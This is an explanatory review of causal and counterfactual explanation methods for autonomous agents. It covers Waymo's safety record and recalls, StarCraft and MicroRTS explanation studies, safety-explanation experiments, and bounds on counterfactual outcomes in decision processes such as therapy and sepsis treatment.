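This test can miss causes when either of two would be enough on its own. If two cars cut in front of the green car at once and one were removed, the green car would still brake for the other, so neither would count as a cause. The philosophical example of the heart attack and the cannonball has the same structure.

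Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways. In each scene, two vehicles were close together in the same lane. The researchers assumed that these two influenced each other and that the other vehicles were unrelated. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true, was 0.768. This was much higher than the score of their earlier reward-based method, but another earlier variant scored higher still.

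The score measures how well the method identifies pairs of interacting vehicles, not whether the stated motives are right. Nobody asked the drivers about their motives, and many reward profiles could lead to the same single action, so "wishes to prioritise safety" is a guess. In one of the four scenes that Howard and colleagues examined in detail, the method identified a plausible interaction, but its explanation would be wrong even if the interaction was real, because the car planned to drive off the road in both simulated versions.

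They did not test whether the explanations helped people understand or predict the vehicles. They describe a related method by Gyevnar and colleagues that explains a vehicle's choices from the vehicle's perspective. This method treats the vehicle's rewards and the other road users as separate kinds of cause, and uses a model of how people select from many causes.

The operator of a driverless car has the actual planning software, so it would not need to guess the reward profile. It can rerun the software with one vehicle removed from the scene, which would explain the car's choice more faithfully than a model fitted from outside.

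Some newer driving systems contain a language model that can answer questions about the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say* cites results from CausalDriveBench, a test of such systems, in which accuracy on causal questions was unrelated to accuracy in predicting the car's path. A correct answer about why a car should brake is therefore poor evidence that the system brakes for that reason.

### What Waymo publishes

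Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to an analysis that *Fortune* reported in November 2026.

Such a comparison is causal only if the human drivers faced similar conditions. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles in dry weather and three in heavy rain, and drive a fifth of their miles in heavy rain. Their overall rate is 1.4. A fleet that drove no better but stayed parked in heavy rain would have a rate of 1.0, which is 29% lower. Waymo uses comparable drivers to avoid this error, so the result depends on how well those drivers match its fleet.

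An overall crash rate is also a poor measure of safety in rare situations, especially if nobody has yet been hurt in them. Recall reports describe some of these situations. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo explained why its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The software already had a feature to avoid blocking buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it could wrongly infer that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

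Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025. Its account implies the counterfactual that the cars would have stayed where they were with the earlier prediction method. That account may have been incomplete. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

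The freeway problem developed in a similar way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. In May, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers another recall that spring, after an empty car encountered an impassable flooded road.

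In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because incursions had recurred despite the earlier restrictions and corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

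Waymo emphasized that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving elsewhere. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

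Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

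The company's low crash rate is compatible with the DMV's ban. A fleet can have a lower overall injury rate than human drivers and still pose an unacceptable danger to road workers, because injuries to road workers barely affect an average over all miles.

The school-bus and construction filings describe what the software did but not how Waymo trained it, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning was involved. Phrases such as "inappropriately prioritizing" could describe a learned policy, hand-written rules or a mixture. *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (2021) reports that a real research car learned lane-keeping from recorded driving through reinforcement learning, but this isn't evidence about how any commercial fleet works.

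### What a regulator needs to find out

In the construction-zone recall, Waymo attributed the incursions to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Better perception could fix a failure to recognize the closure, but it would not help if the car recognized the closure and entered anyway. In that case, the priorities need correcting. The "Description of the cause" field is blank in both this filing and the school-bus one, though both discuss causes elsewhere.

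To tell the two apart, a regulator could ask an operator to rerun the software on the recorded scene with the closure explicitly marked.

| Question after an incident | Comparison needed | Must someone model other people's reactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car fail to recognize the closure? | Same scene, with the closure marked | No, for the car's first different action |
| Did a new release cause the behaviour? | Same scene, with the old and new software | No, for the car's first different action |
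| Would another action have prevented a collision? | Same scene, with the other action carried through | Yes |
| Will the correction work in future? | Many new scenes, with the corrected software | Yes, where people respond to the car |

The operator can answer the first two questions without a causal graph, because it can change its own software's inputs or code and see what happens. To do this, it needs complete recordings, the exact software version and a way to reproduce any random choices. A regulator without access to these has to rely on the operator's account.

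US investigators are examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Whether earlier braking would have prevented it depends partly on what the child would have done if the car had slowed sooner. Investigators can give a range of plausible movements, but no recording can show which one the child would have made.

California's updated rules expand what operators must report. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. These data can show that a problem keeps happening, but a count of hard braking does not show why the vehicles braked. The rules also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, locations, speed or the weather it operates in.

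Before lifting the freeway ban, the DMV mainly needs to know whether the corrected cars will stay out of closed lanes. Replaying the November incidents is a necessary test, but software can pass it by recognizing those cone layouts. New closures provide better evidence, although it accumulates slowly. If the cars met 300 representative closures and entered none, the true rate of entry could still be as high as 1.2%.

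## Explaining a game-playing agent with a causal model

An investigator can rerun a car's software to find out why it entered a closed lane, but most people want an explanation in words. Games are convenient for testing such explanations because researchers can show many people the same agent and measure how well they predict its next move. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy the enemy.

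### Answering "why?" and "why not?"

The agent played a simplified version of the game with four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train marines (soldiers) and attack. The researchers drew a causal graph of nine game variables by hand and labelled each arrow with the action that makes it operate. They call this an *action influence model*. The relevant part is:

- workers → supply depots, when the agent builds a depot
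- supply depots and barracks → army units, when it trains marines
- army units → destroyed enemy units and buildings, when it attacks

The last two variables bring the reward. The graph gives only the directions of influence, so the method learns the equations while the agent learns to play. After each action, the method updates only that action's equations, using the states before and after it. When the agent builds a depot, for example, the method updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

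Someone might then ask why the agent built a supply depot. The method answers in three steps.

1. It finds the variable that the action changes directly, which is the number of depots.
2. It follows the arrows to the reward: depots → army units → destroyed units and buildings.
3. It reports the first variable, the last one before the reward, and the reward variables, leaving out anything in between.

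The agent seeks more depots so that it can have more army units, which it uses to destroy more of the enemy.

To answer "Why not build a barracks?", the method uses the model to find the conditions under which a barracks would have been the better choice, then compares them with the actual ones. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and 22 army units. A barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had three depots and everything else were the same. The method puts only this difference into a template, which produces the answer that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

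The answer leaves out the most useful detail, that the agent has one depot and the model's target is three. That target is a counterfactual in the second sense that Saulières describes, a change in the situation that would lead to a different choice. It doesn't predict the result of building a barracks, which would have left the agent with one depot and three barracks. The paper's formal definition calls for simulating that result, so the example doesn't quite follow it. The method also doesn't infer unrecorded noise, so it can't answer hindsight questions about a particular game. Finding another sequence of actions that would have won is a separate problem.

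### What 120 people learned from the answers

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them into four equal groups. One group only watched video of the agent. A second also received simple explanations, such as that an action was likely to increase a certain variable. The third received causal explanations in the form above, and the fourth received causal explanations with a more detailed graph.

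Participants watched five short clips and could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Simpler explanations | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

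Participants given the standard causal explanations made significantly better predictions than those given video alone (p = 0.006) or the simpler explanations (p = 0.034). When "I don't know" earned no points, the causal group got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for the video group. The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline.

The results for satisfaction were weaker. Participants rated the causal explanations higher than the simpler ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but did not report significantly better understanding. Compared with video alone, only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher.

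The causal explanations had no significant effect on trust, whether measured by participants' confidence in the agent or by their ratings of its predictability, reliability or safety. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists trust as one of three measures and reports that causal explanations "perform better on these measures". *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Puiutta and Veith, correctly reports gains in prediction and satisfaction but not in trust.

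Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction to develop, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If the agent played poorly, a good explanation should not have raised trust in it.

### A good reason that was not the agent's reason

In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that their equations describe the game instead of the agent's policy. The resulting explanations show why an action would be good, but not why the agent chose it.

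An explanation can be true of the environment but wrong about why the agent acted. Suppose the server-room fan's controller has learned to switch the fan to high at noon because afternoons in its training data were hot. An explanation based on the room's causal graph would be that the high setting removes more heat and helps keep the room below 27°C. This is true of the room, but the controller responds only to the clock. On a hot morning it will leave the fan on low, which would surprise an operator who believed the explanation. If all the hot hours in the records were in the afternoon, accurate predictions would not reveal the mistake, just as they could not show whether the fan's neural network was responding to temperature or server load.

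The original StarCraft method predicts the agent's next action without using the policy. It calculates how much each action would change the variable it affects and predicts that the agent will choose the action with the largest change. These predictions were correct 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot.

The follow-up adds a model of the agent, a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent's recorded choices. The tree predicted actions better than the game's equations on all six test tasks, with 97% accuracy in StarCraft. The causal graph determines which of the tree's conditions appear in the explanation, which can make the explanation less faithful. In one example, the tree chooses a supply depot because the agent has four army units and one barracks. The explanation omits the barracks, a real reason for the tree's choice, because they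 aren't on the graph's path from depots to the reward.

The new explanations also name a later action that the current one makes possible. For example, they might say that the agent is training marines so that it can attack. The researchers added this after finding that people often mention future actions when explaining an agent's behaviour. They tested the new explanations on 90 people in three scenarios, again asking for predictions.

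| Scenario | Correct with no explanation | Correct with the original causal explanation | Correct with the new explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, while the original causal explanations clearly did so in at most one. In the attack scenario, the difference was significant (p = 0.019) in a test that treated all 120 answers per condition as independent, although 30 people gave four answers each. A second test gave p = 0.056. The largest gain came in the building scenario, where participants had to say what they themselves would do next. Being told which action came next probably helped them directly.

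### Learning the graph from play

Saulières identifies the hand-drawn graph as the shortcoming of the original method. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) instead learns the graph from the agent's experience. The method draws an arrow from a current variable to a later one if the two are still statistically dependent after accounting for all the other current variables, including the action. The order of events gives the arrow's direction. A neural network then learns how much each cause matters under each action. To explain an action, the method simulates the next few steps and traces the paths from the action to the reward.

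In a test environment with known causes, the method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies, compared with 90.0% for a version that used the network's weights without first learning a graph. In a StarCraft task, it correctly found that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. But it missed the arrow from workers to the money they gather. Yu and colleagues think this is because the agent explored too little of what happens when it builds more workers.

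They also trained the agent inside the learned model, and argue that this makes explanations from the model more faithful to the agent's intention. This is partly convincing, because an agent that practises in a simulation where workers earn nothing has little reason to build them. The missing arrow may therefore help explain the agent's behaviour, even though the graph is wrong about the game. However, the policy is a separate neural network, and it may respond to its inputs in ways that the graph doesn't show.

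A missing arrow can also mislead the researchers. In a spacecraft-landing task, the learned graph had no causes for whether the craft had come to rest. The records show only that there was too little data to find the causes, but Yu and colleagues took their absence to mean that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the policy.

### CausalXRL

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes a more recent method for games in which each player controls many units at once. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game whose state consists of 6,912 numbers. Experts replace these with a few variables that people can understand, such as the number of units of each type on each side.

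For every pair of variables, CausalXRL fits a statistical model that predicts the change in the first from the current values of the second and all the rest. It then estimates the effect of raising the second by a set amount, and draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all positive or all negative. This took at most half a second on the test tasks, while two standard methods based on independence tests took up to 9 and 23 seconds.

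The method assumes the chosen variables include every common cause. Unit counts leave out the units' positions, which could affect both what a player builds and which units survive, so position may be a hidden confounder. The graph also depends on the cut-off. At 95%, it has no arrow from the enemy's barracks to the enemy's heavy units, although only a barracks can produce them in the game. At 99%, it also loses the arrows between the agent's own heavy and ranged units, which the researchers interpreted as a trade-off in what the agent builds.

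To test whether the graphs match the agents' behaviour, the researchers used each graph to predict actions on four benchmarks and compared the results with those of an ordinary decision tree.

| Benchmark | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 88.3% | 90.2% |
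| MicroRTS-Lite | 80.3% | 86.0% |

These are good results for a readable model, but the test included only situations in which the graph contained at least one cause of the action. The results also show that the graph contains useful predictors, though the policy may not respond to them. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as matching the policy's behaviour on recorded games, not as recovering the agent's internal reasoning.

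Eight experienced strategy-game players then tried CausalXRL. When they could see a causal graph of the current situation, all eight answers to a prediction question were correct. When they instead had SHAP values and could look back at earlier states, four of eight were correct. The options in one question were chains, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units. The graph also consists of arrows between unit types, so a correct answer may mainly reflect the player's ability to read the graph.

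The players rated these graphs between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5 on three measures of trust, but did not rate the SHAP display for comparison. Two arrows that formed a loop between heavy and ranged units initially confused one player, who understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained. These arrows disappear at the 99% cut-off. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

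### Importance scores that leave out the policy

da Costa Cunha and colleagues included an explanation experiment of their own in their survey. They trained a neural network f to predict the next state of CartPole and LunarLander from the current state s and action a. They then scored the importance of each state variable sᵢ as

Iᵢ = E[ |∂f(s, a)/∂sᵢ| ],

the average rate at which the prediction changes when that variable changes slightly. In CartPole, the angle of the pole had the highest score, which makes physical sense.

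The survey says these scores show which features matter for the agent's decisions, but the formula doesn't include the policy. The scores for an agent that balances the pole and one that always pushes left could differ only because the agents encounter different states. The formula would give the clock a score of zero for the fan controller that responds only to the clock, because the equation for the room's temperature doesn't include the time of day.

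The network's predicted next states correlated with the actual ones at 0.9997 and 0.994. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each CartPole step lasts only a fiftieth of a second and the cart's position and the pole's angle barely change in that time. A network could predict them well while ignoring the action, as BCOOLER's early networks did when predicting energy use. A better test would be to simulate actions that the agent did not take and compare the results with the network's predictions. Passing that test would show that the network models the pole's motion accurately, but it would not show that the network can explain the agent's behavior.

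The survey also reports that the scores varied 82% less between similar states than scores from random attribution. But a method that gave every variable the same score in every state would not vary at all, and it would explain nothing. The survey describes its random baseline as assigning "uniform importance to all features", which would have given it zero variance, lower than the causal method's. The baseline's actual variance was about 0.075, close to the 0.083 expected from random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so almost any consistent method would have varied less.

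### Recognizing an unsafe agent

Unlike these studies, *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use an explanation to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Its method uses no causal graph. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One part of the explanation gives an action's expected reward and risk of a safety violation if the agent continues with its policy. The other part maps the policy by linking groups of similar situations through the agent's usual actions. xSRL combines the two and marks whether each action serves the task or safety.

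Unlike the importance scores in the survey, the risk estimate depends on the policy, because it concerns what happens when that policy is in control. It shows how dangerous an action is but not why.

The researchers divided 270 people among the three types of explanation and three ways of making the agent safer. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. They then chose which of two agents was safer under the same attack, in which an adversary forces harmful actions. Only one of the agents had a safety mechanism.

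| | Risk and reward numbers | Policy map | Both (xSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about unsafe agents | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers about safe agents | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Chose the safer agent (average of three mechanisms) | 70% | 84% | 81% |

Most participants identified the safer agent, but adding the risk numbers to the policy map did not help them. The study can't show how much any of the explanations helped, because every participant had also watched videos of the agent failing without a safety mechanism and succeeding with one, and no group saw only the videos.

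The explanations were not especially faithful either. The policy map predicted the original agent's actions 63% of the time, but predicted the actions of the agents with safety mechanisms only 32% to 34% of the time. Errors in the risk estimates ranged from 33% to 63% on a normalized scale.

The researchers, rather than the participants, found and repaired the unsafe behaviour. They used the map to find high-risk situations and forced the agent to take harmful actions there, which reduced its safety by about 72% when they attacked half the time. They then added a shield that replaces an action whenever its estimated risk is too high. This made the agent much safer, although a shield based on a learned estimate lacks the guarantee of one based on a correct safety model.

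A stronger test of any of these methods would be to hide a fault in an agent, give people the explanation without a video of the failure, and see whether they can find the fault and correct it.

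## Explaining what would have happened under other actions

A therapist looking back on a finished course of treatment might ask which few decisions, made differently, would have led to a better result. To answer such questions, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, developed an algorithm that searches for the best sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k places. Because the method explains an outcome instead of a policy, it can be applied to decisions made by a person as well as by an agent.

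### Which therapy sessions to change

The data came from a clinical trial in which 77 people with mild to moderate depression received cognitive behavioural therapy. Tsirtsis and colleagues left out four who attended fewer than ten sessions, and the other 73 each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions. At every session, the therapist chose one of 11 themes and the patient filled in a questionnaire about symptoms. The researchers sorted the scores into five severity levels, from 0 to 4, and gave each session a reward of 5 minus the severity. The outcome of a course of therapy is the sum of its rewards.

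With 20 sessions and k = 3, there are about 1.16 million possible sequences. The algorithm avoids trying them one by one by working backwards from the last session. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest total reward expected over the last r sessions, starting from severity s with c changes still available. At each session, the algorithm takes the larger of two values:

- for keeping the recorded theme, R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, recorded theme) h(s′, r − 1, c)
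- for changing it, R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, best other theme) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

The probabilities P are counterfactual, meaning they account for how the patient actually responded that week. Suppose a patient with two sessions left was at severity 3 and stayed there. Keeping the theme gives 2 + 2 = 4. If another theme would have had an even chance of lowering the severity to 2, switching to it gives 2 + (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.5, so the algorithm changes the theme. The amount of computation is proportional to n²mTk for n states, m actions and T steps, which is only 16,500 here.

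When the algorithm could make three changes to a therapist's choices, most patients' expected outcomes improved only modestly, and a fifth improved by more than 3%. Tsirtsis and colleagues concluded that most therapists' choices had been almost optimal. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The algorithm repeatedly replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages rewarding activities. It did so most consistently when the patient's depression had begun to worsen again. A researcher from the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe.

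An expected improvement is weak evidence by itself, because the algorithm can always keep the recorded sequence and so never predicts a worse result. The data were also limited, with at most 1,460 sessions to cover 55 combinations of severity and theme. Therapists may have chosen themes in response to something the severity score does not measure, and that factor would be a hidden confounder. Even knowing every probability exactly would not be enough to answer the therapist's question.

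### Same luck or opposite luck

Suppose actions a and b each succeed half the time, with luck represented by a coin toss, and a has just failed. Whether b would have succeeded depends on how the toss affects each action.

| Coin | Action a | Action b, if the luck is the same | Action b, if the luck is opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Tails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

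Since action a failed, the coin landed tails. Action b would then certainly have failed in the same-luck model, where both actions succeed on heads, and certainly have succeeded in the opposite-luck model, where b succeeds on tails. No experiment can distinguish the two models, because we can try only one action per toss and each action succeeds half the time in both. Mixing the models in different proportions gives any probability between 0 and 1 that b would have succeeded. Beckers (2025) shows in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that experiments also fail to determine this probability when the actions have unequal success rates. The harm done by a drug is similarly hard to measure, because we can't observe the same patient both with and without it.

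Both models could describe real drugs. If half of all infections respond to either drug and half respond to neither, each patient would have the same outcome on both drugs. If half come from a strain that only drug a kills and half from a strain that only drug b kills, each patient would recover on one drug but not the other. A record of which drug each patient took and whether they recovered can't distinguish these cases, but a laboratory test for the strain could settle the question for a particular patient.

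A third possibility is that some chance is irreducible, so no hidden fact settled in advance what b would do. In that case, a's failure is no evidence about b, which would have had its usual 50% chance of success. Beckers formalized this idea in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024). *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), also by Beckers, offers it as a compromise in a long debate between Judea Pearl, who developed structural causal models, and the statistician Philip Dawid. Beckers agrees with Dawid in rejecting the assumption that everything has a deterministic cause, and with Pearl that a general theory of counterfactuals is still possible. But the 50% figure also depends on the assumption that there is no hidden strain.

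### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). It gives every possible next state j a random score gⱼ, drawn from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The state that occurs is the one with the highest value of

log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ.

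This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, one infers which scores are consistent with what happened, keeps those scores, and substitutes the probabilities for a different action.

In the example, a's failure means that failure scored higher than success. The Gumbel-max model assumes that both actions have the same luck, so action b, which has the same probabilities as a, would have failed too. If b normally succeeded 80% of the time instead, the model would give it a 60% chance of succeeding where a had failed. The figure is below 80% because a's failure suggests bad luck that would also have affected b.

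Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome i happened. Write pᵢ for its probability under the actual action and p′ᵢ for its probability under the alternative. The condition is that if

p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ,

then outcome j would not have happened instead. In one of their examples, the alternative leaves the observed outcome's probability at 25% and lowers another outcome's from 30% to 25%. Some causal models that fit the data perfectly still imply that the less likely outcome would have replaced the observed one. Stability excludes them.

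This intuition is reasonable but remains an assumption. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their model from other models that give the same probabilities. Their model gives the wrong answer for two drugs that kill different strains.

When there are only two outcomes, the stability assumption also makes the probability that a better action would have prevented a failure as low as the data allow. This may partly explain the modest improvements in the therapy study, although that study has five levels of severity rather than two outcomes.

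### Bounds instead of a single answer

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first released in 2025, calculate a range of answers across many causal models. Each model assigns probabilities to all the possible rules that give a next state for every combination of state and action. With the therapy study's five states and 11 actions, there would be 5⁵⁵ rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many to search. Lally and colleagues proved that simple formulas give the exact bounds. If action a led to outcome o, and we assume nothing about luck, the probability that b would have led to outcome j is

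- at least (P(j | b) − 1 + P(o | a)) / P(o | a), or 0 if this is negative
- at most P(j | b) / P(o | a), or 1 if this is greater.

These bounds can be widest for rare failures, which are often the ones people investigate. Suppose action b reduces failures by a fifth. If failures fall from 90% to 72%, the probability that b would have prevented a particular failure is between 20% and 31%. If they fall from 10% to 8%, that probability is between 20% and 100%.

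To narrow the bounds, Lally and colleagues assumed stability and added a second condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under this condition, the observed outcome cannot be less likely in the imagined case than it would normally be under the alternative action, and an outcome that was possible but did not happen cannot be more likely than normal. They added the condition because the Gumbel-max model can give odd results. In their example, two outcomes were equally likely in one state, but neither happened. In another state, their normal probabilities are 40% and 60%, and the Gumbel-max model changes these to 35% and 65%, although the observation favours neither outcome. Monotonicity keeps them at 40% and 60%.

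The table shows how much the assumptions matter after a, which succeeds half the time, has failed.

| Assumption | Chance that b would have succeeded, if it normally succeeds 50% of the time | The same, if it normally succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None about luck | 0% to 100% | 60% to 100% |
| Gumbel-max model | 0% | 60% |
| Stability and monotonicity, as Lally and colleagues apply them | 0% | 60% to 80% |
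| Irreducible chance | 50% | 80% |

When both actions succeed half the time, the two conditions reduce the range to exactly zero, which rules out both opposite luck and irreducible chance. The bounds are therefore guaranteed only for models that meet both conditions. A user can drop either condition if an expert considers it implausible.

Lally and colleagues measured the average width of the bounds for a single step in five simulated tasks. With both conditions, the average ranged from 0.08 in a predictable grid world to 0.55 in an unpredictable one, and was 0.14 in a sepsis simulator. Without the conditions, the averages were only slightly larger, at most 0.65, which the researchers took as a sign that the conditions are not too restrictive. But the averages omit every outcome with an upper bound of zero, including those that stability rules out, so they don't reflect stability's strongest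 effect.

The bounds also changed which actions the method recommended. Lally and colleagues looked for the policy with the best worst-case reward. In the unpredictable grid world, this policy kept to the recorded actions when it could not guarantee an improvement. After a near miss, its lowest total reward in sampled runs was 14, compared with −598 for the policy based on the Gumbel-max model. After a disaster in the sepsis simulator, both policies had to depart from the recorded actions. The Gumbel-max policy had a higher average reward but a lower minimum, and neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

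Across 100 recorded paths per task, the robust policies also had better worst-case values on average. They could not have done worse, because they were chosen to maximize that value. But the gap can be large. In the sepsis simulator, the robust policies averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for the other policies.

### When the probabilities are estimates

The 2025 method assumes the transition probabilities are known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti's *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, released in October 2026, replaces each probability with a confidence interval estimated from data. The new bounds cover every set of probabilities within the intervals and, for each set, every causal model that meets the two conditions.

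In the predictable grid world, the researchers calculated bounds on the total reward a better policy would have earned on each of 100 recorded paths. The better policy's true average reward is 333.

| Data used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
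| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

As data accumulates, the width of the bounds approaches 138 but doesn't fall below it, because the remaining uncertainty is about luck. The therapy study had 73 courses of treatment, so its statistical uncertainty alone could be substantial.

The extended method also finds the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a chosen expected reward. It uses the same kind of backward calculation as Tsirtsis and colleagues but assumes the worst probabilities within the bounds at every step. The Gumbel-max model often gave too small a number, so its recommended changes might not have been enough to reach the chosen reward.

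In one grid-world run, the agent walked into a fire. When the method could change one action, it changed the second move, sending the agent back towards the start. Most of the imagined runs then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. When the method could change two actions, it corrected the move that had led into the fire, and more than 60% of the imagined runs reached the goal. The decision that looks like the mistake therefore depends on the result the reviewer wanted.

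These bounds assume no hidden confounders. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for a hidden factor that stays the same throughout, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The method keeps the factor the same in the imagined course of treatment and treats the remaining randomness as irreducible. The user sets a limit on how much the factor can change the odds of each outcome, or estimates one by hiding each recorded vital sign in turn and measuring its influence.

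They tested this on 20 simulated sepsis cases, in which rewards ran from −10 for death to 10 for discharge. The recommended policies improved the total reward by an average of 7.4 for diabetic patients and 5.0 for the others. Individual results varied widely, and the test was too small to show how well the approach would work elsewhere.

### Explanations that change the input

Many "counterfactual explanations" of agents identify a change in the input that would have changed the action. They describe only the policy, so they avoid the problem of luck.

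According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), researchers had previously applied such explanations only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Gajcin and colleagues released a software library with four methods and tested it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent moved bikes between five stations based on an input of 38 numbers. For each of 100 situations, the methods searched for a similar one in which the agent would have chosen a different transfer.

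One method spent about 16 hours training a generative neural network, which then produced each explanation in under a millisecond. Only 82% of the situations it generated were plausible, which here meant obeying three rules, such as that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. The other three methods searched the simulator, and their situations always obeyed the rules, but each explanation took between 35 seconds and three minutes. Even the explanations that changed the least of the input changed 31% of it on average, about 12 of the 38 numbers, which is a lot for an operator to take in. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

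They introduce the idea with a walking robot that justifies turning left by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight. But these methods do not establish what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, a method might show that the agent would have sent bikes to another station if that station had been emptier, but not whether sending them there would have prevented a shortage. One method does search for different past actions, but it looks for ones that would have led to a different decision rather than a better result.

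Stability can also be a disadvantage in this kind of explanation. Beckers argues that if an agent chooses partly at random, stability biases the imagined output towards the actual one. This makes it unnecessarily hard to find an input that would have changed the decision.

### What to say after a failure

An explanation of a failure should separate what usually happens from what would have happened in the particular case. Suppose a patient did not recover on drug a, which works for 50% of similar patients, while drug b works for 80%. If those rates are right, the probability that drug b would have worked for this patient is at least 60%, however chance links the outcomes under the two drugs. If both drugs work for 50%, the doctor should say that the records cannot show whether drug b would have worked. Reporting only the Gumbel-max answer of 0% would present an assumption as a fact about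 the patient.

The same caution applies to a learned simulator that generates a convincing alternative version of events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that the simulator must infer the hidden circumstances of the actual case and then hold them fixed. Otherwise, its output is only "conditional generation with causal language attached".

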